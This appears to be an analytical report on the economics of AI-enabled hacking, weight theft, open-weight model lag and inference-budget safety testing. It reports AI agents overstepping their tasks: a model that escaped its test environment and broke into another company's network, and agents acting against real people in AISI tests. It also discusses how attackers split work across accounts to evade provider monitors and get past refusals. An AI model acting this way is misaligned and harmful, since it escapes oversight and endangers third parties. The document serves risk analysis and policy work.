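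Actual spending data show what happens on the far side of the dip. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, gave models 39 exercises from hacking competitions, three times each. When they raised the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, from $0.80 to $2.10 per run, its success rate rose from 76% to 86%. The cost per success also rose, from about 34 cents to 48 cents, and each additional success cost about $1.50. (The paper's own cost figures are three times as high, because it divides the cost of all three rounds by the number of exercises solved in an average round.)

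### How much a rational attacker would spend

An attacker who wants to make money cares about the value of the target as well as the cost of a successful attack. The following calculation illustrates how the two relate, but it doesn't describe how real attackers behave.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised success by about the same amount. Call this amount b, so that b = 0.05 means 5 percentage points per doubling. The success rate with a budget of t tokens is then

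S(t) = a + b × log₂(t)

where a sets the starting level. If a successful attack is worth V and each token costs p, the attacker's expected profit is

V × S(t) − p × t

The attacker should keep adding tokens until the last one costs as much as it adds to the expected winnings. Setting the derivative to zero gives

V × b / (t × ln 2) = p

and multiplying both sides by t gives

p × t = V × b / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × b × V

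The left side is the total spending. The price of tokens cancels out of the right side, so the best amount to spend depends only on b and the value of the target, V. When b is 0.05, the best amount is about 7% of V.

The next table shows what this means for a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and gains 5 percentage points each time the number of tokens doubles.

| Value of the target | Best spending | Success at $1 per million tokens | Success at 50 cents |
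|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 | $7 | 14% | 19% |
| $1,000 | $72 | 31% | 36% |
| $10,000 | $721 | 47% | 52% |
| $1 million | $72,000 | 81% | 86% |

The attacker concentrates spending on valuable targets. When the price of tokens halves, the attacker spends the same on each target but gets twice as many tokens, which raises the success rate by 5 percentage points.

Cheaper tokens can increase total spending by making more targets worth attacking. In this example, a target has to be worth at least $38 to cover the cost of an attack, or $19 if the token price is halved.

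The value of b varies a lot. AISI's illustration implies 0.054. In *AgentXploit* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, OpenAI's coding agent Codex went from 38.4% to 45.8% with four times the token limit, which puts b at about 0.037. In the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, raising the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 gave values from roughly 0.02 for GPT-5.5, which had already solved almost everything, to 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.8. For values of b in that range, the best spending would be about 3% to 20% of V.

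This depends on several assumptions, and the weakest is probably that b stays constant. Success can't rise above 100%, and GPT-6.2 Astra had already reached that on Zero Energy, so spending more than the run needs there would be pointless however valuable the network. At the low end, a budget of 10 million tokens gives no chance of finishing The Last Ones. The last row of the table also requires 72 billion tokens, far more than anyone has tested on such an attack.

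The calculation also assumes that the attacker makes one attempt at each target and spends the whole budget on it. If a run can stop as soon as it succeeds, the best spending limit rises by a factor of 1/(1 − S), so an attacker with a 31% chance of success would raise the limit by about 45%. Retries matter more, because if every short attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker could keep trying for an average of $40 per success, and cheaper tokens would then lower spending. The formula suits an attacker who faces targets of unknown difficulty, some of which need far more tokens than others.

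It also counts only the cost of tokens and the value of what is stolen. A spy agency may not value a target in dollars, and a criminal has to consider the risk of prison. An attacker with $50 can't spend $721, even if the odds are good. A better scaffold may also help more than spending money on more tokens. In *AgentXploit*, a specialised system scored 59.3%, compared with 46.3% for Codex with the same limit per task.

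### Does the price keep anyone out?

In *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, written before OpenAI released o3, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, expected the cost of long reasoning to help prevent misuse, at least for a while. He argued that many feared attackers, such as extortionists, have little money and would use a cheap tool but wouldn't spend much on AI. If the best results needed a lot of computing for every task, they would have to buy it from one of a few large companies, which have good reasons to stop them.

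The part of this argument about money now looks weak. Leicht's example of how expensive AI had become was a $200 monthly subscription, which is more than the median cost of breaking into Zero Energy and about 20 times the average cost of one of AISI's hacking runs. Any extortionist who poses much of a threat could afford $168.

Prices are also falling, as Leicht expected. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell by 61% from one OpenAI model to the next. At the low end of the market, AISI estimates that 100 million tokens on DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19. That model is much weaker, and didn't get as far on The Last Ones as Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its low token price doesn't mean a successful attack is cheap.

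Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that cost still matters to poorly funded groups that attack many networks, expect little from each and don't need to succeed every time. A thousand attacks at $168 each would cost $168,000, which makes sense only if the average attack brings in more than $168. For these groups, expensive computing may limit how many victims they can afford to target more than it prevents crime altogether.

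Attacks also take less skill than they used to. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that Claude Code can now write and run attack scripts on demand, though some people may still find it daunting to install. RAND's researchers also saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had done to the same system. A network that has been attacked once and only partly repaired may therefore be cheaper to attack again.

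The evidence better supports the other half of Leicht's argument, that large companies would be able to refuse. When Kassianik and colleagues first tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it refused in 106 of 117 runs and succeeded in 9.4%. Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117. After the team's account had passed an OpenAI identity check, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose to 87.2%. Other things may have changed between the two sets of runs, but a jump that large suggests that access matters far more than a few dollars of computing.

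OpenAI has since tightened its refusals. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra didn't refuse the other 8.5%, and an attacker can ask more than once. The full cost of an attack includes the cost of getting past the safeguards, which none of the figures above include. No company can enforce refusals on a model that anyone can download, which matters for the next section on stolen and open-weight models.

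Leicht worried that the temporary relief could lead to bad laws. If legislators exempted open-source models because criminals couldn't afford to run them, the exemption would remain after prices fell.

### What defenders get for their money

Kassianik and colleagues tested whether more computing helps defenders as much as attackers. They compared the hacking exercises with a set of investigations, in which a model searches a company's security records to work out what an intruder did. The investigations had 31 scored questions about two incidents, a website defacement and a ransomware attack. The table compares scores under a limit of $0.80 with scores under the full allowance of $2.10 per run.

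| Model | Attack, $0.80 to full | Defence, $0.80 to full |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 91.3% to 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% | 73.0% to 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 74.1% to 81.0% |

Extra money improved attack more than defence for two of the three models. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence, but it had almost no room to improve on attack. Opus 4.8 had little room to improve on defence, so its result is weak evidence. The best evidence is from DeepSeek v4 Flash, which had plenty of room to improve. When the team doubled the model's budget again, to $4.20, its defence score rose by only 0.9 points, well within the margin of error.

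Kassianik and colleagues think extra money helps an attacker because it allows more chances to recover from a false start. An investigator that has overlooked the crucial record usually just runs more searches. DeepSeek v4 Flash made over 4,400 tool calls under the $2.10 limit, while Opus 4.8 scored much better with 603. This fits AISI's view that computing helps most when a model can check its own work, since a model can tell when an attack has succeeded but can mistake an incomplete investigation for a finished one.

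Another problem with the defence scores is that the investigation data have been public since 2017, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could earn half or more of the points without looking at any records. The pattern might be different for a new incident.

Besides investigating break-ins, defence includes finding weaknesses before an attacker does. This is much the same work as attacking, so there is no obvious reason why extra computing would help with it less than with attacking. When AISI tried several frontier models on its own research platform, every one of them found faults worth fixing. The defender can also work with the owner's permission and full access to the system, which an attacker lacks.

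Another option is to have an AI defend the network during the attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 as both attacker and defender on a simulated company network of 13 computers. With no defender, one attack gained control of 11 computers in a little over 4 hours, and another got only partway in 5 hours. Against the Opus defender, the attacker needed about 12 hours and gained control of 6 computers, but it still reached its goal. With a weaker model defending, the attack was almost as quick as with no defender, and the attacker again gained control of 11 computers.

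If cost rises with time, a good defender roughly tripled the cost of that attack but did not prevent it. One or two runs per set-up are very little evidence, but they suggest that costs measured on undefended ranges are too low for an actively defended network. They may also suggest that defenders who use a cheaper model get very little protection for their money.

### Real campaigns and who notices them

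In November 2025, Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign in which AI had done almost all of the hacking. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls it the first of its kind and says that by mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen does contract cybersecurity work for the US government, and its report argues for more spending on such work, so its claim that a threshold has been crossed should be discounted somewhat.

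It also lists the "Hugging Face incident" of July 2026, in which an AI model escaped from its test environment and broke into another company's network. The model exceeded its task rather than being misused by an attacker, so the incident provides no evidence of what attackers will pay.

The two espionage cases also provide little evidence about price. Booz Allen gives no costs for them, and Leicht expected high prices to keep out other attackers, not states. A government that wants another government's secrets could easily pay a few hundred dollars, or a few hundred thousand.

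Such an attacker has more reason to worry about being caught. Whoever hosts a model can see what it reads and writes, and a long run gives the host more to look at and more time to act. GPT-6 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy took almost two days. A monitor with a 5% chance of detecting an attack each hour would catch one of that length about 89% of the time.

But the same monitor would catch GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack, which took 15.4 hours, only 55% of the time, and its fastest attack 24% of the time. The 5% is invented, and a real monitor's chance of catching an attack would depend on what the model was doing each hour. A faster model leaves less time to notice an attack, even if the monitoring is as good as before.

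An attacker can also divide the work among several conversations or accounts, so that no single one looks alarming. OpenAI has improved how its safeguards handle information from more than one conversation, and it gives its monitoring systems more context for users it considers high-risk. It also describes monitoring whole runs, including visible reasoning, though this seems to apply to use inside the company. These measures make sense, but there are no published figures for how often they catch a long attack or mistakenly flag a legitimate security tester.

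Anthropic's report shows that a provider can discover a campaign on its own service, but not that it will do so early. The campaign was already large by the time of the report. Companies can only report the campaigns they find, so the public record would look much the same whether they were missing one in ten or nine in ten.

Even people who know that a run involves hacking can notice trouble too late. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in AISI's tests used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and made real-time monitoring one condition for resuming them.

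## Toby Ord's forecast for stolen and downloadable models

A company can no longer refuse to help an attacker who has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), whether the attacker stole them or the company published them for anyone to download. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that the theft and publication of weights were becoming less important, because more of a model's ability was coming from computing that the user has to pay for.

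### The argument

Ord started from reports that AI companies were gaining little from larger pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If pre-training had stalled at roughly the level of GPT-4, further progress would have to come from somewhere else, and OpenAI's o1 had just shown that longer reasoning could supply it. Ord gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

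By this rule, 100 times more computing per task is equivalent to about 25 times more pre-training, or 1.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

The weights store the result of pre-training, but whoever runs the model has to pay for inference on every task. Ord draws four main conclusions from this. Stolen weights are worth less, because the thief still has to pay for the computing. Open-weight models matter less, for good and ill, for the same reason. A company can run fewer copies of a new model at once. And the first AI systems to match people at a job may cost more than the people do. (Ord also thought the shift would undermine laws that pick out risky models by their training compute.)

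Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had argued much the same in January 2025. At its highest setting, OpenAI's o3 had cost about $3,000 per task on a set of visual puzzles, and Kidd doubted that terrorists who stole such a model could afford to get much use out of it.

But Kidd also saw that the shift could help thieves. If ability comes from inference, companies can keep their models smaller, and a smaller file is easier to steal. One proposed defence is to cap how much data can leave a data centre. Under a hypothetical cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a 3-terabyte model would take 300 days to copy out, and a model a tenth of that size would take 30.

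### Fewer copies, longer runs

The chips that trained a model can run many copies of it once training ends. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the number in the millions. If the chips can run 1 million copies and each task then comes to need 100 times as much computing, they can run only 10,000.

In a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), Ord adds that a company could instead keep all the copies and slow each one down. Amodei expected models to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so a hundredfold slowdown would leave them at 0.1 to 1 times human speed. Whether the company runs fewer copies or slower ones, the chips do 1% as much work in a day.

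The comparison is with an imaginary model that is just as capable but got all its ability from pre-training. The number of copies won't necessarily fall from year to year, since companies keep buying chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months. If the total grew that fast, it would make up for a hundredfold increase in about five years, or sooner if the models also became more efficient.

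Kidd expected each task to need about 1,000 times more computing than people had assumed, which weakens a well-known scenario from the writer Holden Karnofsky. In it, the developer of the first human-level AI uses the computers that trained it to run several hundred million copies for a year. Dividing by 1,000 leaves several hundred thousand copies, still far more than the research staff of any AI company.

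The same chips produce about as much text in a day whether they do many short runs or a few long ones, so a team that reads runs in full can check about the same share of them. Suppose each copy does one task a day, and a task grows from 1,000 tokens to 100,000, so that the number of daily runs falls from a million to 10,000. At 250 words a minute, reading one run in full goes from 3 minutes to 5 hours. A team that could read 1,000 of the short runs can now read 10 of the long ones, which is 0.1% in both cases.

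The team does gain if it can judge a run from a summary or a sample, or if it only has to decide which runs to allow, because it has 100 times fewer decisions to make. But each run it misses is more capable and has longer to do damage.

### Will the first human-level systems cost more than people?

Ord reasons that each tenfold increase in inference may raise the cost of using a system up to tenfold. If a system that would have cost $1 an hour needs 100 times as much inference, it could cost $100 an hour, which is more than many workers earn. Ord sees a benefit in this, because researchers could study such a system, and politicians could see it work, before it was cheap enough to change the economy.

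So far the forecast looks wrong for jobs that models can do well. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree for $251, far less than an engineer would charge for the 2 to 17 weeks that Epoch AI estimated the job would take them.

For many other jobs, it is too early to tell. When Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports, none could reliably meet its standards. The first model that can meet them may be expensive.

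### What a thief saves

An appendix to Ord's February essay makes it possible to check how much a thief would save. Over its lifetime, a model uses roughly this much computing:

C ≈ N × D + P + d × N × I

N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and P is the computing for post-training, the later stages of training. The last term is the computing for deployment, where d is the number of times anyone uses the model and I is the number of tokens per use. Someone who steals the model needs computing only for this last term.

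Ord puts D at roughly 10 trillion tokens for a GPT-4-class model. The next table leaves out P and assumes runs of 100 million tokens, the budget AISI allows on The Last Ones.

| Runs on the stolen model | Tokens used | Share of the computing that theft saves |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 100 billion | 99% |
| 100,000 | 10 trillion | 50% |
| 1 million | 100 trillion | 9% |
| 10 million | 1,000 trillion | 1% |

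Ord's argument therefore applies to someone who steals a model to run a rival AI service, but barely to a criminal group. A gang that made 1,000 attacks would have avoided 99% of the computing. The real saving would be larger, because the table leaves out post-training and overstates the computing needed to re-read a run's record.

By October 2025, Ord had moved some way towards this view. In the revised version, he says that inference scaling "somewhat" reduces the value of securing weights and the importance of open-weight models, a qualifier the February essay lacked. He adds that some misuse could become easier. Someone who wants help with only a few tasks, such as acquiring a biological weapon, can use a lot of computing on each, so more models become good enough to help. By the rule of thumb, a model with a tenth of the pre-training can catch up by using about 27 times the inference,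 unless its performance plateaus first.

Ord had also raised the level at which pre-training might stall from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which amounts to conceding that the weights had become more valuable in the meantime.

Brown takes a position between the two versions. In his slides, he calls inference capacity "strategically undervalued" and weights relatively less important than before, but says securing the weights "still matters enormously". His example of a serious attacker is a state that can easily spend $10 million on inference. At $85 a run, the price of Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, $10 million buys about 118,000 runs. This is close to the second row of the table, where the weights and the inference are worth about the same.

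Few criminals would train their own model, so their realistic alternative to stealing one is downloading an open-weight model. Stolen weights are therefore most valuable to them in the months before an open-weight model matches the stolen one.

### When the computing goes into training

So far the extra computing has happened at deployment, when someone uses the finished model. Ord distinguishes this from computing during training. A company can have a model work on problems at length, keep the best results, and train a new model to produce them directly, a step called distillation. The company pays for the long reasoning once, and anyone who steals or downloads the new model's weights gets the resulting ability without paying for that reasoning.

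Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind published in 2017. It began with a network that estimated the best moves and the likely winner from a given position. A search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, which improved play but took more computation. After the program had played 25,000 games against itself, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of each game. The improved network then guided a stronger search, and Ord estimates that this cycle repeated about 1,160 times.

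After 40 days the full system had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The network alone, with no search, scored 3,055, about as good as a human professional. A thief who ran the stolen network without search would therefore have had a professional-level player using very little compute, but not a superhuman one. Distillation removed much of the protection in this case, although search still added over 2,000 points.

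Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied to Kidd that if a model costs 1,000 times more than usual to deploy, its maker has a good reason not to sell it and to use it to train successors until the cost comes down. Outsiders might never see the expensive version. Ord also worried that a company could make its best models much more capable without anyone outside knowing.

As of October 2025, Ord knew of no company that had made the full cycle work for language models, and he took that as a reason for doubt. But a simpler version, reinforcement learning, is routine. The model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever worked, so much of the computing goes into running the model. According to Brown, DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to every question during this training.

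Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, is a recent case where the product of this computing was released as public weights. It shares its base with Kimi K3 and differs mainly in that it received substantially more reinforcement learning (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot paid for that training, and anyone has been able to download the resulting model since November.

### How far behind are the downloadable models?

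It wouldn't matter much who could afford to run open-weight models if they were years behind closed ones. Several groups have measured the gap by finding the earlier closed model that performed about as well as a given open-weight model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate findings for general ability and for hacking. AISI uses its own hacking tests, most recently in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

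| Source | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | Average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September | Time horizon | Best available | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
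| AISI, December | Network attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 5 months |

A lag like Raschka's depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day every day since, because no better open-weight model has come out. Earlier releases don't show a steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

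The gap does seem wider for hacking. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scores 160, just below two closed models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). The best closed models score 171. Epoch AI warns that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, reached a similar estimate. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own about five months after Anthropic announced the first model that could. Uren (2026) had argued in June that open-weight models made it moot to debate who should have access to Mythos. On AISI's tests, that claim was a few months early, because the best open-weight model at the time only matched Opus 4.6.

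According to Maier, Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publishing it by weakening its ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The changes may have helped with exploits in particular, but the model was still very capable of attacking networks. It matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three of AISI's new simulated networks.

Raschka compares open-weight models only with publicly available closed models, and points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

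A model could be only three months behind and still do little harm. Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights, because little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. A wave of serious software flaws then came to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the claim but admits that it makes him nervous and that "fine" may not be the right word.

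Even if Lambert is right, this is poor support for Ord, because the obstacle Lambert describes is that attackers must do several things besides find a flaw, not that computing costs too much. When Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 build attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, each working attack cost only about $1,000.

### How fast the price falls

The protection Ord describes also weakens as computing gets cheaper. Kidd estimated that inference prices were falling about tenfold a year. Brown suggests that something costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year, a 10,000-fold fall that would take four years at Kidd's rate.

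AISI has compared closed models with later open-weight models on the same tasks, using list prices. The first two rows of the table cover hacking tasks that both models solved every time. The third row covers a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5.

| Closed model | Later open-weight model | Months between | Fall in price |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 | 4 | 2.5-fold |
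| Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $0.28 | 5 | 45-fold |
| Opus 4.5, $85 | GLM-5.2, $46 | 7 | 1.8-fold |

As annual rates, these figures would be roughly 15-fold, 9,000-fold and 3-fold, so they don't measure one steady trend. Part of the drop is a one-off saving from switching to a company that charges less. The tasks that both models always solve are also the easier ones, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did much worse than Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. The 1.8-fold fall is probably the most relevant figure for long attacks, but it comes from one simulated network.

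Price comparisons between current models can make open weights look cheaper than they are, because the open-weight model is usually less capable. Suppose an open-weight model costs a tenth as much per attempt as a closed one, but solves 60% of a set of tasks while the closed model solves 80%. It would then be 7.5 times cheaper per task solved, rather than ten times. That would still be a big saving, but it wouldn't help someone who needs a task done that the open-weight model can't do.

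An attacker without access to the best closed models currently has to wait roughly four to seven months for a downloadable equivalent, which will probably cost less when it arrives. Defenders can use that time to fix flaws with the closed models. AISI stresses that the wait can't be extended once the weights are published, because nobody can recall them.

### Who has the hardware?

Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, or weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes of memory, about 47 times what a 32-gigabyte gaming card has. In a data centre, the model would fit on one or two servers with eight chips each.

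Most individuals can't run that at home, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run it and sell them access. Moonshot had a strong reason to want this. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. AISI also used outside hosts for its own tests of open-weight models.

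A host can still watch for misuse and close accounts, so renting restores some of the control lost when weights are open. But there are many hosts, and an attacker needs only one that doesn't check. Ord expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls to become less effective as more companies can supply inference.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. If the same lag applied to hacking, a home computer could run a model like Mythos Preview by about April 2027. This is very uncertain, because long attacks also need memory to store the record of the run.

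A stolen closed model is harder to use than a published one because no company openly sells access to it. The thief needs their own machines, or rented ones whose owner doesn't check closely how they're used. This would stop most individuals, but probably not a well-funded criminal group. Such a group could manage a server or two, but would struggle to run thousands of copies.

For states, the limit is how many copies they can run. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Kidd argued that even if a government stole a leading model, the country with the most chips and power could still outcompete that government. If China stole an American model and both countries ran it on the same share of their chips, the United States could run about seven times as many copies. That advantage would matter in a race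 to search millions of programs for flaws, but it would do little to protect a single network, because a few copies might be enough to break in.

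## Gemini 3 Deep Think and the budget that safety tests assume

AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and the results depend on how much computing power the testers let a model use. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models think for longer, and published no safety results with the update. When critics objected, Brown, who works at a rival company, replied that the real problem was how the whole industry tests its models.

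### What Google released

In Deep Think mode, a model explores several possible solutions in parallel before it answers, as Doshi (2025) explains in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*. Google DeepMind gave an earlier version its own model card, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which is a public summary of the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. For the next version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) treated Deep Think as an optional setting of the main model.

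The February update scored much higher. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The other scores in the table come from two posts by Mowshowitz, *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026).

| Model | Released | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---:|
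| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | December 2025 | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | February 2026 | 84.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 77.1% |

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, asked whether he had missed the model card, and said that skipping one after such a jump "seems nuts". He also worried that companies have an incentive not to disclose risks, since doing so attracts criticism that silent companies avoid.

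After correcting an earlier statement, Google said the increase in ability didn't trigger the requirements of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. It said it had run extra safety tests anyway and would share them soon. Mowshowitz was glad of the tests but said the delay and the claim that they weren't required were both unacceptable.

Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) covers an earlier, similar complaint about a late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google replied that AISI and other outside testers had checked the model. In both cases Google said it had done the testing, but the public couldn't see the results when the model came out.

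### Could outsiders have built it?

Brown thought the critics were focusing on the wrong issue. If Deep Think was just Gemini 3 Pro with more compute and a good scaffold, anyone who built a similar scaffold could already have had most of its abilities, and could have gone further by spending more. On this view, Google should have found those abilities when it tested Gemini 3 Pro, and releasing Deep Think changed little except that casual users no longer had to build the scaffold themselves.

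Mowshowitz replied that more testing was needed either way. If Google's scaffold was no better than what outsiders could build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a similar one, and OpenAI and Anthropic should have done the same with their models. If it was better, it needed its own tests. He also thought Brown undervalued convenience, because much of the difficulty in using $1,000 of computing well is working out how, so a product that does it for exactly $1,000 gives a malicious user something new.

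The updated Deep Think turned out to run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model that Google had not yet released on its own, rather than on Gemini 3 Pro. In the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 77.1% without Deep Think, so most of the jump from 45.1% to 84.6% came from the new model. Deep Think had added 14 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score at 100 times the cost. It added 7.5 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, though that was a third of the points left to gain.

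The critics were right about this release, for a reason they didn't know at the time: Google had released a new and much more capable model with no public safety results, and nothing suggests that outsiders could have matched it with the old one. Deep Think is therefore a poor example of Brown's general argument, though the argument doesn't depend on it.

According to Mowshowitz, Google concluded in later safety reports that Deep Think looked no more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro once its extra cost was taken into account. Adjusting for cost makes sense if the concern is a criminal on a tight budget, but it is much less reassuring if the concern is a government.

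### What Brown wants testers to do

Brown argues that a model's ability varies with how much is spent running it. He therefore proposes that testers run a model at several budgets, publish the whole curve, and estimate what it could do at budgets too large to test. He also proposes that companies write inference compute into their safety frameworks. He repeated the case at the machine-learning conference ICML in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*.

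Brown suggests asking, for example, how a model would perform if someone spent $1,000 on inference with a really good scaffold. The organisers of ARC-AGI already report cost next to score, but few others do. Brown says most companies' frameworks date from around 2023, before longer reasoning made much difference. By early 2026, GPT-5.2 scored far higher on the hardest tests at its "extra high" setting than at "low".

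In his slides, Brown says that safety tests typically cost less than $100. He expects a state to spend $10 million, which is 100,000 times that figure.

Testing at higher budgets can also reveal dangerous uses that only states can afford now but criminals will be able to afford later. If prices fall tenfold a year, a run that costs $10,000 today will cost $100 in two years. A company that pays for that run today learns roughly what a much poorer attacker could do in two years, and has that time to prepare.

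### How far a projection reaches

The measured curves stop far below $10 million. AISI's largest budget on The Last Ones was 100 million tokens, which cost about $85. That is unusually large for a test, but still just below Brown's $100.

Suppose testers run a model 100 times at each of three budgets, $1, $10 and $100, and it succeeds 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Each tenfold increase in budget adds 10 percentage points, so a straight-line extrapolation predicts 80% at $10 million, five tenfold increases above $100.

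With 100 runs at each budget, chance alone gives that prediction a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to over 100%. The interval also assumes that the line stays straight. If the model stopped improving at $1,000, it would never get past 40%, and testers could not tell this from the three measurements. The tests would cost about $11,000 in total, and a single run at $10 million would cost about 900 times as much.

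A state might instead split the money across 100,000 runs at $100 each, which would make very rare successes matter. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 runs on average, a test of 100 runs has a 99% chance of producing no successes, while the state can expect ten. Those successes help the state only if it can recognise them.

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind staff, argues that forecasting is most promising for gains from extra inference, where researchers have found some regular trends. Gains from better scaffolds are harder to predict because a new scaffold can come from anywhere. Gains from assets that testers don't have, such as a government's classified data on software flaws, are the hardest to predict, and testers struggle to measure even their current effect. The paper acknowledges that it is currently difficult for companies to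 base important safety decisions on forecasts.

A steep curve at $100 is therefore good reason to worry about a $10 million budget, but a flat curve is weak evidence of safety because an attacker may have a better scaffold.

### A month-long run takes a month to test

Brown argues that testing is harder for models that work for months, because the only way to know for sure how a model behaves after a month is to run it for a month. Testers can try many budgets at once by running copies in parallel, but the steps within each run still have to happen in order.

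Paying for faster output helps only a little. A fast mode like Anthropic's, which produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly, could cut 30 days of text generation to as few as 12, but it wouldn't speed up the other programs or the people an agent has to wait for.

A large company can afford to repeat the test. At the earlier estimate of $270 a day for an agent on GPT-6.2 Astra, a 30-day run costs about $8,100, and a hundred runs in parallel cost about $810,000. But if none of the hundred goes wrong, the testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. If 10,000 customers ran such jobs, there could still be up to about 300 failures a month.

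The short time between releases is the bigger problem. Google released its two versions of Gemini 3 Deep Think less than three months apart. A month of testing, a few weeks of repairs and another month of testing would take up almost all of that time, and the company might have a newer model before it had finished checking the old one.

Governments have even less time. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare. A two-month run couldn't finish in that period, and a month-long run would leave no time to study the record or test a fix.

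Shorter tests are a risky substitute because problems can appear late in a run. OpenAI paused a long-running model over failures that its pre-release tests had missed, as a later section describes. A company could instead limit how long customers may run a new model, and raise the limit only as its own runs get longer, so that customers aren't the first to encounter late problems. This would slow down the customers who most want long runs, and it wouldn't work for open-weight models, whose users set their own limits.

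### Which frameworks mention a budget?

The clearest requirement is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their legal duties. Ord points out that the code requires them to account for inference compute. This is weaker than requiring them to test at a particular budget or publish the budget they used.

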